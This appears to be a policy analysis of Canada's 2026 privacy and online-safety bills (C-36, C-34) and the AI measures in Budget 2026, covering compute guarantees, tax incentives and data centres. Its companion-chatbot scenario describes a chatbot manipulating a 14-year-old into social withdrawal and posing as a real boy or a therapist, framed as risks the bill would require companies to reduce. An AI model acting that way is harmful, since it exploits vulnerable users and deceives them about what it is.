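C-36 is the government's third attempt in six years to replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA, after bills in 2020 and 2022 lapsed. The bill still relies mainly on consent, as the law firm Fasken points out in its bulletin *Bill C-36* (2026).

The bill's new provisions are more ambitious. They would make privacy a fundamental right in law and strengthen people's right to have their data deleted. Companies would have to treat children's information as sensitive and handle it to a higher standard, and the regulator would have to consider "the best interests of children" in all its work. Every organization would need a written privacy program, scaled to the amount and sensitivity of the information it holds.

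Section 63 of C-36 provides for an explanation and human review of automated decisions, according to Gowling WLG. The definition covers simple rules and statistical formulas as well as AI. If a lender's software rejected a loan application, the applicant could find out why and ask for a person to review the case. The lapsed AI act would have required companies to act against biased output beforehand. Under C-36, an applicant who never suspects unfair treatment may never ask, so a pattern of bias across thousands of applications could go unnoticed.

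The government has not promised a full ban on surveillance pricing. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the official backgrounder gives "inappropriate surveillance pricing" as an example of an unfair use of personal information. The word "inappropriate" implies that some personal pricing is acceptable, probably including student discounts. Loyalty offers, regional prices and discounts for new customers are harder to classify. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Solomon said that if the bill passes, one of his first acts will be to ask the regulator for guidance on surveillance pricing.

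Published accounts of the penalties differ. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives a maximum of 3% of global revenue, while The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* gives $25 million or 5%. These are probably two tiers, one for penalties the regulator imposes and a higher one for offences. C-27 had the same two pairs of figures, and C-34 has a similar structure. Either tier would be a large change from PIPEDA.

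The most disputed part of the bill is its choice of regulator. C-36 would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer, to a new commissioner within the Digital Safety Commission. On its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia objects that cabinet would appoint the commission and that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investors. OpenMedia adds that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators this way. The lapsed AI act drew nearly the same criticism.

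Experts interviewed for Global News's *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* were divided. A single regulator has a practical advantage when a company's safety and privacy problems involve the same data, as they often do with chatbots. It could also save companies from conflicting instructions on matters such as how to check ages. The need for stronger penalties is a weaker argument for the change, since Parliament could give the existing commissioner the power to fine. The bill calls for the regulator to consider innovation when enforcing the law, which makes its independence from the minister for AI more important.

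C-36 has moved more slowly than C-34. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows no debate before MPs left for the summer. The bill still had nearly all its stages to go through when they returned in September, and it is unclear how far it got during the autumn. Even if the bill passed quickly, its protections would not apply soon. Geist estimates that the law would take effect in about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

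### A 14-year-old and a companion chatbot

Suppose a 14-year-old girl in Winnipeg spends an hour every evening with a companion chatbot, an app that simulates a friend or partner. In December 2026, the only federal law written for her situation is PIPEDA, which covers how the company handles her personal information but not the chatbot's replies. The Privacy Commissioner could investigate a complaint and make recommendations.

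If Parliament passed C-34 as Miller introduced it, a companion app would first have to meet the definition of a chatbot service. Osler lists five conditions, including that the public can use the service, that its replies are human-like, and that it can simulate a lasting relationship over several sessions. A companion app would easily meet them. It would also need enough users to pass the threshold in the regulations, or cabinet would have to designate it. Small companion apps may be as risky as large ones, so a threshold designed for large social media companies could exclude some of the products that worry parents most.

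The girl could keep her AI companion account because the age limit of 16 applies to social media, though she might lose Instagram. The company would have to build in whatever child safety features the regulations require, but it would have to check ages only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the service gives access to pornography. A company that doesn't know she is 14 can't easily treat her as a child. The regulations will have to address that, perhaps by making the child-safe settings the default for everyone.

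The duties about the conversation itself are more specific.

| What happens | What the company would have to do | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| She writes that she wants to hurt herself | Interrupt the conversation at once and direct her to a crisis service where she can reach a person | C-34 |
| The chatbot poses as a real boy, or as a licensed therapist whose advice she might follow | Take adequate measures to reduce the risk of this | C-34 |
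| It pleads with her to skip a party and stay online | Take adequate measures against manipulation that may lead to social withdrawal | C-34 |
| She wants to report what it told her | Provide an easy way to report it and a contact person | C-34 |
| The company stores her messages and uses them for advertising | Have valid consent and treat the messages as sensitive | C-36 |
| She asks the company to delete them | Respect her right to deletion, subject to any exceptions in the law | C-36 |

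The company must adequately reduce the risk, so one manipulative reply would not automatically break the law. The commission would have to judge whether the company had tested the chatbot properly and corrected the problems it found. The crisis rule is firmer because it specifies what must happen when a user expresses an intention to self-harm. It will still depend on software recognizing that intention, which a 14-year-old may not express plainly.

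If she wrote instead that she planned to attack her school, the company would again have to interrupt the conversation and direct her to a crisis service, but it would not necessarily have to call the police. C-34 requires companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying police of a risk of death or serious injury, along with statistics. A company without criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none. This is a notable gap, given that OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. One argument for caution is that automatic reports could send police to the homes of teenagers who were joking or writing fiction. Regulations could later add a duty to notify police, but MPs will vote on the bill without knowing whether that will happen.

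The Digital Safety Commission would enforce both bills' protections for this girl, through its online safety staff for C-34 and its privacy commissioner for C-36. Her parents could send the commission a submission about the chatbot's behaviour, and the commission could investigate, order changes and impose a penalty. They could not use C-34's complaint procedure for removing content, which applies only to social media. C-34's remedies are mostly regulatory, and a family seeking compensation would still have to sue the company under other law. If Geist's estimate is right, the girl will be about 18 when the privacy rules begin to protect her.

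### The debate about the most capable models

Neither C-34 nor C-36 is aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models, and the June strategy included no plan for a law aimed at them. Gowling WLG confirms that C-36 has no successor to the lapsed AI and Data Act. C-34 would cover OpenAI or Google as operators of a chatbot that Canadians use, but not as developers of the underlying model.

C-34 applies to chatbots that the public can use, so it would not cover a model whose maker has limited its release, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, even if the model could damage a bank or a power grid. It probably would not cover an AI agent that a company runs on its own network either. C-36 would apply if either system handled personal information commercially, but a cyberattack on a power grid is not mainly a privacy problem.

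Advocates of stronger rules have welcomed C-34. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it "an important first step" in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) and said its effectiveness would depend on the details. A law for developers could go further by including the independent audits and risk tiers proposed during the 2025 consultation. It might require companies to have their strongest models tested before release and to report serious incidents.

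The government prefers laws aimed at particular harms, and DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* describes the strategy as a signal that Canada would handle AI risks this way. One reason is Solomon's view, from 2025, that there is little point in Canada regulating alone. Another argument for targeted laws is that legislators know what they are trying to prevent, so a rule about a chatbot that encourages suicide is easier to write than one about every dangerous use of a general model.

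Solomon's reason has become harder to defend since June. C-34 would place duties on American companies and base the penalties on their worldwide revenue, so the government evidently believes that Canada can regulate foreign AI companies by itself. It can't as easily inspect a model in California that nobody in Canada can use yet. Canada could make safety testing a condition of selling a model to Canadians, but a developer might respond by releasing its best models there late or not at all. That would be a serious drawback for a government that wants 60% of businesses to use AI. People worried about the most severe risks may find it worth accepting, but the testing condition would protect Canadians only partly, since an attacker abroad could still use the model against them.

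### The safety institute, certification and labels

Canada has no law for AI developers, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute depends on companies' cooperation to test their models. C-34 doesn't change that, because it gives the Digital Safety Commission, not the institute, the power to investigate and issue orders. The government's investment in Cohere commits the company to keep working with the institute, but Cohere's models are not the most capable. It is unclear how much the institute's staff and testing have grown since June.

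C-34 could also help safety researchers by allowing the commission to accredit people whose main purpose is research or education related to the law, and to order companies to share data with them. A university team might use the data to study how often chatbots fail to recognize a suicidal user. Such data would show problems in real conversations that laboratory tests can miss, but the procedure is not designed to let researchers examine a new model before its release.

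The Canada Trusted AI Certification is separate from these duties, so a chatbot company could meet every requirement in C-34 as introduced without holding a certificate. If the commission accepted certification as evidence that a company's safety measures were adequate, companies would have a reason to apply, and certifiers would need criteria strict enough for a regulator to rely on. Otherwise, the certificate's value will depend mostly on whether customers, including federal departments, ask for it.

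C-34 is the government's first legislative step on identifying AI-generated material. It would require social media companies to take adequate measures to label synthetic content that meets criteria in the regulations, where labelling is reasonable. This duty falls on the platform where someone posts an image, whereas the watermarking that the government promised in June to work on would fall to the company whose system made the image. A platform can label an image reliably if the maker has marked it. If the maker has not, or if someone has removed the mark, the platform has to rely on detection software, which can miss synthetic images and label genuine photographs as AI-generated.

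## Budget 2026 and the first programs, June to December 2026

The government launched the National AI Literacy Initiative, part of Pillar 2 on skills, on 9 September 2026, three months after promising it in the June strategy. The $13 million program, run with the Edmonton institute Amii, aims to reach one million students and more than 50,000 educators. ISED had given no sum for the initiative in June, so the $13 million was the first indication of what the government would spend on it, though it may not be new money.

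The student target is the same as in June, but the number of educators is far higher. ISED had planned to train just over 3,000 schoolteachers and give them learning kits. The two figures probably count different things. Training a teacher takes hours of an instructor's time, while reaching an educator may only mean that someone has downloaded a lesson plan or opened an online course. "Educators" could also include college instructors as well as schoolteachers. Both figures could also be right if trained teachers pass the material on, since 3,000 teachers who each shared it with 16 colleagues would bring the total reached to 51,000.

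The budget fits this explanation. The $13 million comes to about $12 for each person the program is meant to reach. If Amii spent all of it on the 50,000 educators, each would get $260 of training, roughly what a school pays for one day of a substitute teacher. The money is enough to distribute good material widely, but not to give many people a course with an instructor.

### The AI measures in the budget

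Champagne presented the budget on 5 November 2026 under the title "Masters of our destiny". In the table of contents of Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), the chapters on investment and the economy have headings for nuclear power, airports, forestry and the wine sector, but none for AI. The measures relevant to the AI strategy are spending, tax breaks and guarantees.

| Measure | April pillar | Sum | New money? |
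|---|---|---|---|
| Financial backing for 500 MW of sovereign compute | 4, compute, and 5, companies | None in the pledge | New pledge |
| Government Transformation Fund | 3, adoption | $1 billion over five years | Yes |
| Fellowships for technical experts in government | 3, adoption | $17.6 million over five years, or $21.8 million by another account | Yes, for an idea from June |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | 1, protection | $176.3 million over five years | Yes |
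| Changes to the research tax credit | 5, companies | – | Change to an existing credit |
| Canada Growth Incentive | 5, companies | $715 million over five years in lost tax revenue | Yes |
| Secure digital links with Europe | 6, partnerships | None | No |

None of these measures is for AI skills, and the two tax measures are open to companies in any field. Emily Osborne of the Canadian Shield Institute thinks the sums reveal the government's real priorities. In *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (2026), she compares them with $50 billion to upgrade the electricity grid and $6.5 billion for the forestry sector.

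The grid money could do more for AI than anything in the table, although the comparison with forestry is fair. ISED admitted in June that the power available for large AI projects was limited, and data centres need a grid connection to operate. The new power would also go to homes and factories, so only part of the $50 billion would help AI companies.

### Guarantees for 500 megawatts

The government promises to "enable Canadian AI companies to access 500 MW of sovereign AI compute" through "backstops and offtake agreements" that draw in private capital. In an offtake agreement, a customer promises to buy a set amount of what a project will produce. A backstop is a guarantee that someone else will pay if the customer does not. Ottawa has used similar tools to get carbon capture and mining projects started, according to Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW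 sovereign AI compute pledge*.

The tools address a problem with how data centres are financed. Developers borrow against long contracts, which a large foreign company can sign but a start-up with two years of cash cannot. The start-up therefore struggles to get compute, and without compute it struggles to grow into a customer that lenders would trust. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to Carney who helped design the $2 billion compute strategy, called this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

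Scott reports that the government was apparently still working out the design. It seems likely to group start-ups into pools and guarantee their commitments to buy compute. Suppose 20 start-ups together promise to pay a data centre $200 million a year for ten years. If some fail and the data centre loses a quarter of that income after the fourth year, it will be short $50 million a year. The government would cover the shortfall until the owner found other customers, at a cost of up to $300 million over the remaining six years.

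In a compute shortage, the owner would find new customers almost at once, so the guarantee would cost very little. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told Scott that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". The guarantee would cost the government the most in an AI industry slump, because many start-ups would fail just as falling compute prices reduced the value of the machines.

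The pledge has no price partly because the cost of a guarantee, unlike that of ordinary spending, depends on how many customers default. Two private projects give an idea of what 500 MW would cost to build. Bell plans a $50 billion, 1.2 GW data centre in Saskatchewan, which works out to about $42 million per megawatt. EverWind's $10 billion data centre in Nova Scotia will have 95 MW, or about $105 million per megawatt. The two totals may not cover the same things, especially the processors, but they suggest a range of about $21 billion to $53 billion for 500 MW. The government would guarantee only part of that.

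The 500 MW and the 850 MW in the June strategy also measure different things. In June, ISED counted the sovereign capacity that private partners had proposed to build by 2030. The November figure is the amount of compute that Canadian AI companies should be able to use. If the guaranteed contracts are for space in the data centres that ISED had already counted, the pledge adds no capacity to the June plan. It would make some of those data centres easier to finance and reserve up to 59% of the 850 MW for Canadian companies. If the contracts are for other data centres, the sovereign total could rise to 1,350 MW, only about a quarter of the 5.5 GW that ISED expects Canada to need.

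The 500 MW target exceeds Canada's available AI data centre capacity, which is 300 MW according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited by Scott. Mullin thought the target reasonable but warned that it might be "only a small share of demand by 2028, 2029". Jaxson Khan, the former ISED adviser, said the plan could give Canada a strong competitive advantage if the government set the right terms.

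The terms include the meaning of "sovereign", which Osborne says the budget documents do not clearly define. She also says Canada does not have a good record of keeping the dominant American providers out of its sovereign compute. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) describes the 500 MW as "domestic" capacity, which an American-owned data centre in Quebec could provide. A start-up that only needs processors may not mind American ownership, but a guarantee to an American operator would be hard to justify as a sovereignty measure.

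### More technology and fewer public servants

Prime Minister Carney launched a new federal organization, Digital Transformation Canada, on 3 September (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada*, 2026). It brings together existing groups such as Shared Services Canada and the Canadian Digital Service, and will lead the adoption of AI across the public service. The government had given that job to an Office of Digital Transformation a year earlier. It plans a separate law for Digital Transformation Canada.

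*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the budget will give the Government Transformation Fund $1 billion over five years. The fund is for "transformative" information technology projects in general, although headlines treated it as money for AI. Replacing a 40-year-old payroll database, for example, might qualify without involving any AI. The fund averages $200 million a year for the whole federal government, which can pay for a few large projects or many small ones.

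The fellowships will bring private-sector experts into government for short periods. They appear to be the Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows program that Carney promised in June. Pringle gives the cost as $17.6 million over five years and Osborne as $21.8 million. The lower figure may leave out money that departments already had. Either way the program is small, since $17.6 million would pay for about 18 fellows at a time at $200,000 a year each.

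Osborne sees promise in the fund but points out that the government has given no details of the projects. Departments could use it to build their own systems with Canadian suppliers, much as France built its own secure messaging service for public servants. That would support Pillar 5, because the government would be acting as the anchor customer it promised to be. If departments instead used the fund to rent more software from American companies, it would help only with adoption.

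The government also remains "on track" to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. The Public Service Alliance of Canada, the largest federal union, objects in its statement *Budget 2026* that the government promises a lot while it keeps cutting the workers who would deliver it.

The order of events supports the union, although the government could answer that better software will raise productivity by letting fewer people do the same work. A large government computer project usually takes years and needs experienced staff to explain the old system, test the new one and run both for a while. If those people leave by 2029, departments will lose them before many of the projects are finished. Having fewer staff will also make it harder to keep the June promise of a human in the loop for meaningful decisions, because each official will have more automated decisions to review and less time to disagree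 with any of them.

### A budget for the regulator

The June strategy had no money for a regulator to enforce the privacy and online safety laws. The November budget includes $176.3 million over five years, or about $35 million a year, for the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, which would enforce both. In 2024 the government set aside only $5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner, a post it never created.

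The commission faces the same risk on a smaller scale, because Parliament still has to pass the bills that would establish it. The Liberals have a majority, so the main question is when they will pass. It is less certain that $35 million is enough. The commission would have to review the safety plans of social media and chatbot companies, investigate complaints, decide on exemptions from the age limit, and supervise privacy in every business that the law covers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner already has a budget for some of the privacy work, and the government could transfer that money along with the work.

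The government was less specific about AI safety. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget chapter on security and sovereignty, says the government is "advancing the safe and responsible use of artificial intelligence". The chapter's opening lists of new and recent measures include safer online spaces and the protection of children, but not AI. The list of actions "already taken" prematurely includes stronger privacy protections, since the privacy bill had not become law. NetNewsLedger mentions funding for AI governance alongside the money for digital regulation.

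### Tax breaks for research and for selling a company

*What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (Kervin, 2026) lists changes to the research tax credit among its first items. The credit, known as SR&ED (scientific research and experimental development), returns part of what a company spends on research. Smaller Canadian-controlled companies can receive it in cash even if they have no taxable profits, so it is often an important source of money for AI start-ups. A company that pays engineers to develop a new model can usually claim the credit, but a furniture maker cannot claim it for a chatbot subscription, because buying finished software is not research. The credit therefore serves Pillar 5 much more than Pillar 3. Several members of Solomon's task force had asked the government to change it.

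The Canada Growth Incentive applies when a company's owners sell their shares. It exempts up to $15 million in capital gains, the profit from selling an investment, on shares in eligible companies. It also gives investors more time to put their gains into another Canadian company before they have to pay tax on them. The government expects the two measures to cost $715 million over five years, according to *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026).

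The exemption is modelled on an American rule for "qualified small business stock", which lets early investors avoid federal tax on gains of up to US$10 million, or ten times what they invested. Canadian technology and investor groups had campaigned for an equivalent in October under the name "Bet on Canada". They argued that founders and investors would otherwise prefer the United States.

McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to implement QSBS-style tax incentive and 'level playing field' with US*, sets out the Canadian conditions. The company must be private and Canadian-controlled, its assets must not exceed $100 million when it issues the shares, and it must operate mainly in Canada for at least two years afterwards. A founder who makes $15 million selling a business would keep nearly 96% of that amount, compared with 71% before, a difference of about $3.7 million.

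In June the government said it would look for ways to encourage people who had made money from technology companies to invest it in new AI start-ups. The second part of the incentive does this, at least in general terms. Under the existing rule, an investor who sells shares in March 2027 can defer the tax by reinvesting the proceeds in an eligible company by the end of 2028. The new rule would allow up to five years in some cases. The extra time would help because good start-ups do not all appear within a year or two of a sale, and a rushed investor may choose badly.

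The first part has much less to do with reinvestment, because a founder gets the exemption whether she puts the money into a start-up or a cottage. It could even weaken the second part. If the exemption removes nearly all the tax on her $15 million, she gains almost nothing by reinvesting within the time limit to defer the rest. The extra time matters mainly to people with larger gains or with shares that don't qualify for the exemption.

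Neither part is limited to AI, so some of the money will go to people who sell software firms, breweries or machine shops and reinvest in similar businesses. The investor groups had also asked for a broader deferral that would include people who invest through corporations or funds. The government has therefore kept about half of its June promise, since it made reinvestment easier but did not direct the money to AI, and attached the measure to a larger tax break that does not depend on reinvestment.

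Champagne was more positive, saying the incentive would "create this circle of investment so that innovators, employees, reinvest". The groups behind the campaign also welcomed it. Benjamin Bergen, now head of the venture capital association, called it an important step. Claudio Rojas of the National Angel Capital Organization, which represents people who invest their own money in young companies, called it "the strongest signal in a decade" for those who take risks at the earliest stages.

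### The Compute Access Fund

The Compute Access Fund has moved further than most of the programs in the June strategy. On 26 November, Solomon announced $52 million for 45 companies, including a surveillance technology firm in Ottawa and a virtual health care platform in Kitchener. With the $66 million that 44 companies received in May, the fund has now committed about $118 million to 89 companies, as Riehl (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. The November money came from the fund's existing $1 billion, which includes $700 million that the government added in June.

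Solomon also changed the subsidy. The fund covers up to half of a company's bill from an ordinary cloud provider. It used to cover two thirds if the provider was Canadian, and will now cover up to 80% if the provider is "sovereign" and Canadian-owned. With the maximum subsidy, a company with a $400,000 bill would pay $200,000 for an American cloud service and $80,000 for a qualifying Canadian one.

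Under the new rates, a Canadian provider can charge up to two and a half times as much as an American one before the customer is worse off, compared with one and a half times under the old rates. Solomon argues that the extra demand will support investment in infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed in Canada". This may well work over several years, as new data centres open. Until then, Canadian providers could capture part of the subsidy by raising prices. The Logic, a business news site, quotes ISED's statement in the June strategy that smaller firms have "no affordable domestic option".

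The Compute Access Fund's ownership rule is also stricter than the rest of the strategy. ISED dropped Canadian ownership from its definition of sovereign infrastructure in June, but the fund takes ownership into account. A company that rents processors from a foreign-owned, Canadian-run data centre might therefore be using sovereign compute under the strategy's definition and still get only the 50% rate.

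The fund remains slow. The last call for applications closed in July 2025, so the companies that Solomon named in November 2026 had probably waited at least 16 months. An AI start-up can run out of money or change its product in that time. The May and November rounds came six months apart and averaged $59 million. At that pace, the government would need more than seven years to commit the remaining $882 million.

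Applications are open again, but only for projects in health and life sciences. Applicants need fewer than 500 employees and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital, which excludes the youngest start-ups. They must also have a plan to sell their product and an agreement with a compute provider. The fund accepts compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million.

### Data centres and the supercomputer

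The large sovereign data centres are at an earlier stage. ISED took proposals from 15 January to 15 February 2026 and planned to sign memoranda of understanding with the most promising developers, according to its page *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*. These memoranda do not commit either side to build or pay for anything. The law firm Torys (2026) describes their purpose as exploring how the government might support a project. The backstops in the November budget could be one form of support. In May, Solomon announced that the government and the telephone company TELUS were "advancing work" on a large data centre project in British Columbia (Government of Canada, 2026).

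Meanwhile, foreign companies are taking up Canadian capacity on their own. Anthropic is the customer for EverWind's data centre in Cape Breton and will run its Claude models there from late 2027, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre*. The data centre's 95 MW equals almost a third of the AI capacity available in Canada today. The project brings investment and construction work to Nova Scotia, but it also illustrates why start-ups have trouble finding space, since a developer that can sign Anthropic has little reason to negotiate with 20 small companies.

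On 3 September, 23 companies signed federal principles on how data centres affect their neighbours, promising that their facilities would not raise power prices or waste water. The signatories include Anthropic, Bell, Cohere, Google and Meta, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*. Public opinion was turning against data centres at the time, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada’s new data centre framework* (2026).

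The principles partly address Sonja Solomun's complaint in April that Canada had no real framework for the environmental effects. They cover the two effects residents are most likely to notice. But a pledge is much weaker than a regulation, and this one will be hard to check. Electricity prices rise for many reasons, and a company can nearly always argue that its data centre was not the cause.

The public supercomputer has a budget and a timetable, but the government has not yet chosen who will build it. *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (Government of Canada, 2026) invited applications on 15 April 2026, two weeks before the government published the six pillars. Companies can take part only as partners of a university or other non-profit applicant. All of the money was already in the 2024 and 2025 budgets. Solomon expects to name the winner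 early in 2027.

Torys notes that the program covers seven years of design, construction and operation, starting in 2026–27. It therefore ends in March 2033. If the machine is not ready until 2031, the date in the June strategy, the program will pay for about two years of use. Supercomputers go out of date within several years and use a lot of electricity, so a later government will have to decide soon after the machine opens whether to keep paying for it.

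### The growth fund and the health mission

The $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund had apparently made no investments by early December. In June, officials promised details within months. The government has since shown that it is willing to buy shares in AI companies, with up to $1.6 billion for Cohere, but the growth fund could not have covered that sum. Smaller companies that hoped for growth capital under Pillar 5 are still waiting for rules on who can apply.

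McIntyre reports that the government also plans to merge the Business Development Bank of Canada with Export Development Canada, which finances exporters. The development bank runs LIFT, one of the two main adoption programs in Pillar 3. A single lender could be convenient for an AI company that needs money both to grow and to sell abroad, but the merger could slow LIFT down by taking up managers' time.

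The $200 million health mission also shows little sign of progress. It had no measurable target in June, and the government does not seem to have published one since. The closest step so far is the new health and life sciences call under the Compute Access Fund. It will pay for companies' computing, which may produce useful tools, but it does not commit hospitals and companies to a common goal, as a mission is meant to.

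Pillar 6 has advanced mostly through agreements with Germany and the European Union. Osborne writes that the government mentions secure digital connections with Europe in the budget but doesn't fund them. The data cable that Canada and the EU discussed in October therefore still needs funding.

### The opposition and the vote

Little of the opposition parties' criticism was about AI. NDP leader Avi Lewis said that "Christmas came early for the billionaires", referring to the budget's large new deduction for business investment. His objection could also apply to the Canada Growth Incentive, because only people who sell a very successful company can use the full $15 million exemption. The Conservative finance critic said that none of the government's spending was "making a difference on the ground".

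It is unclear whether the House of Commons had finished voting on the budget by early December. The Liberals have a majority, so approval is almost certain, but it would not by itself release any money. The tax breaks need legislation, the commission needs its two bills, and the Government Transformation Fund needs Parliament to approve spending. The law implementing the 2025 budget did not pass until the following March. The main estimates, due by 1 March 2027, will be the first documents to show how much of the $1 billion departments can spend in the coming year.
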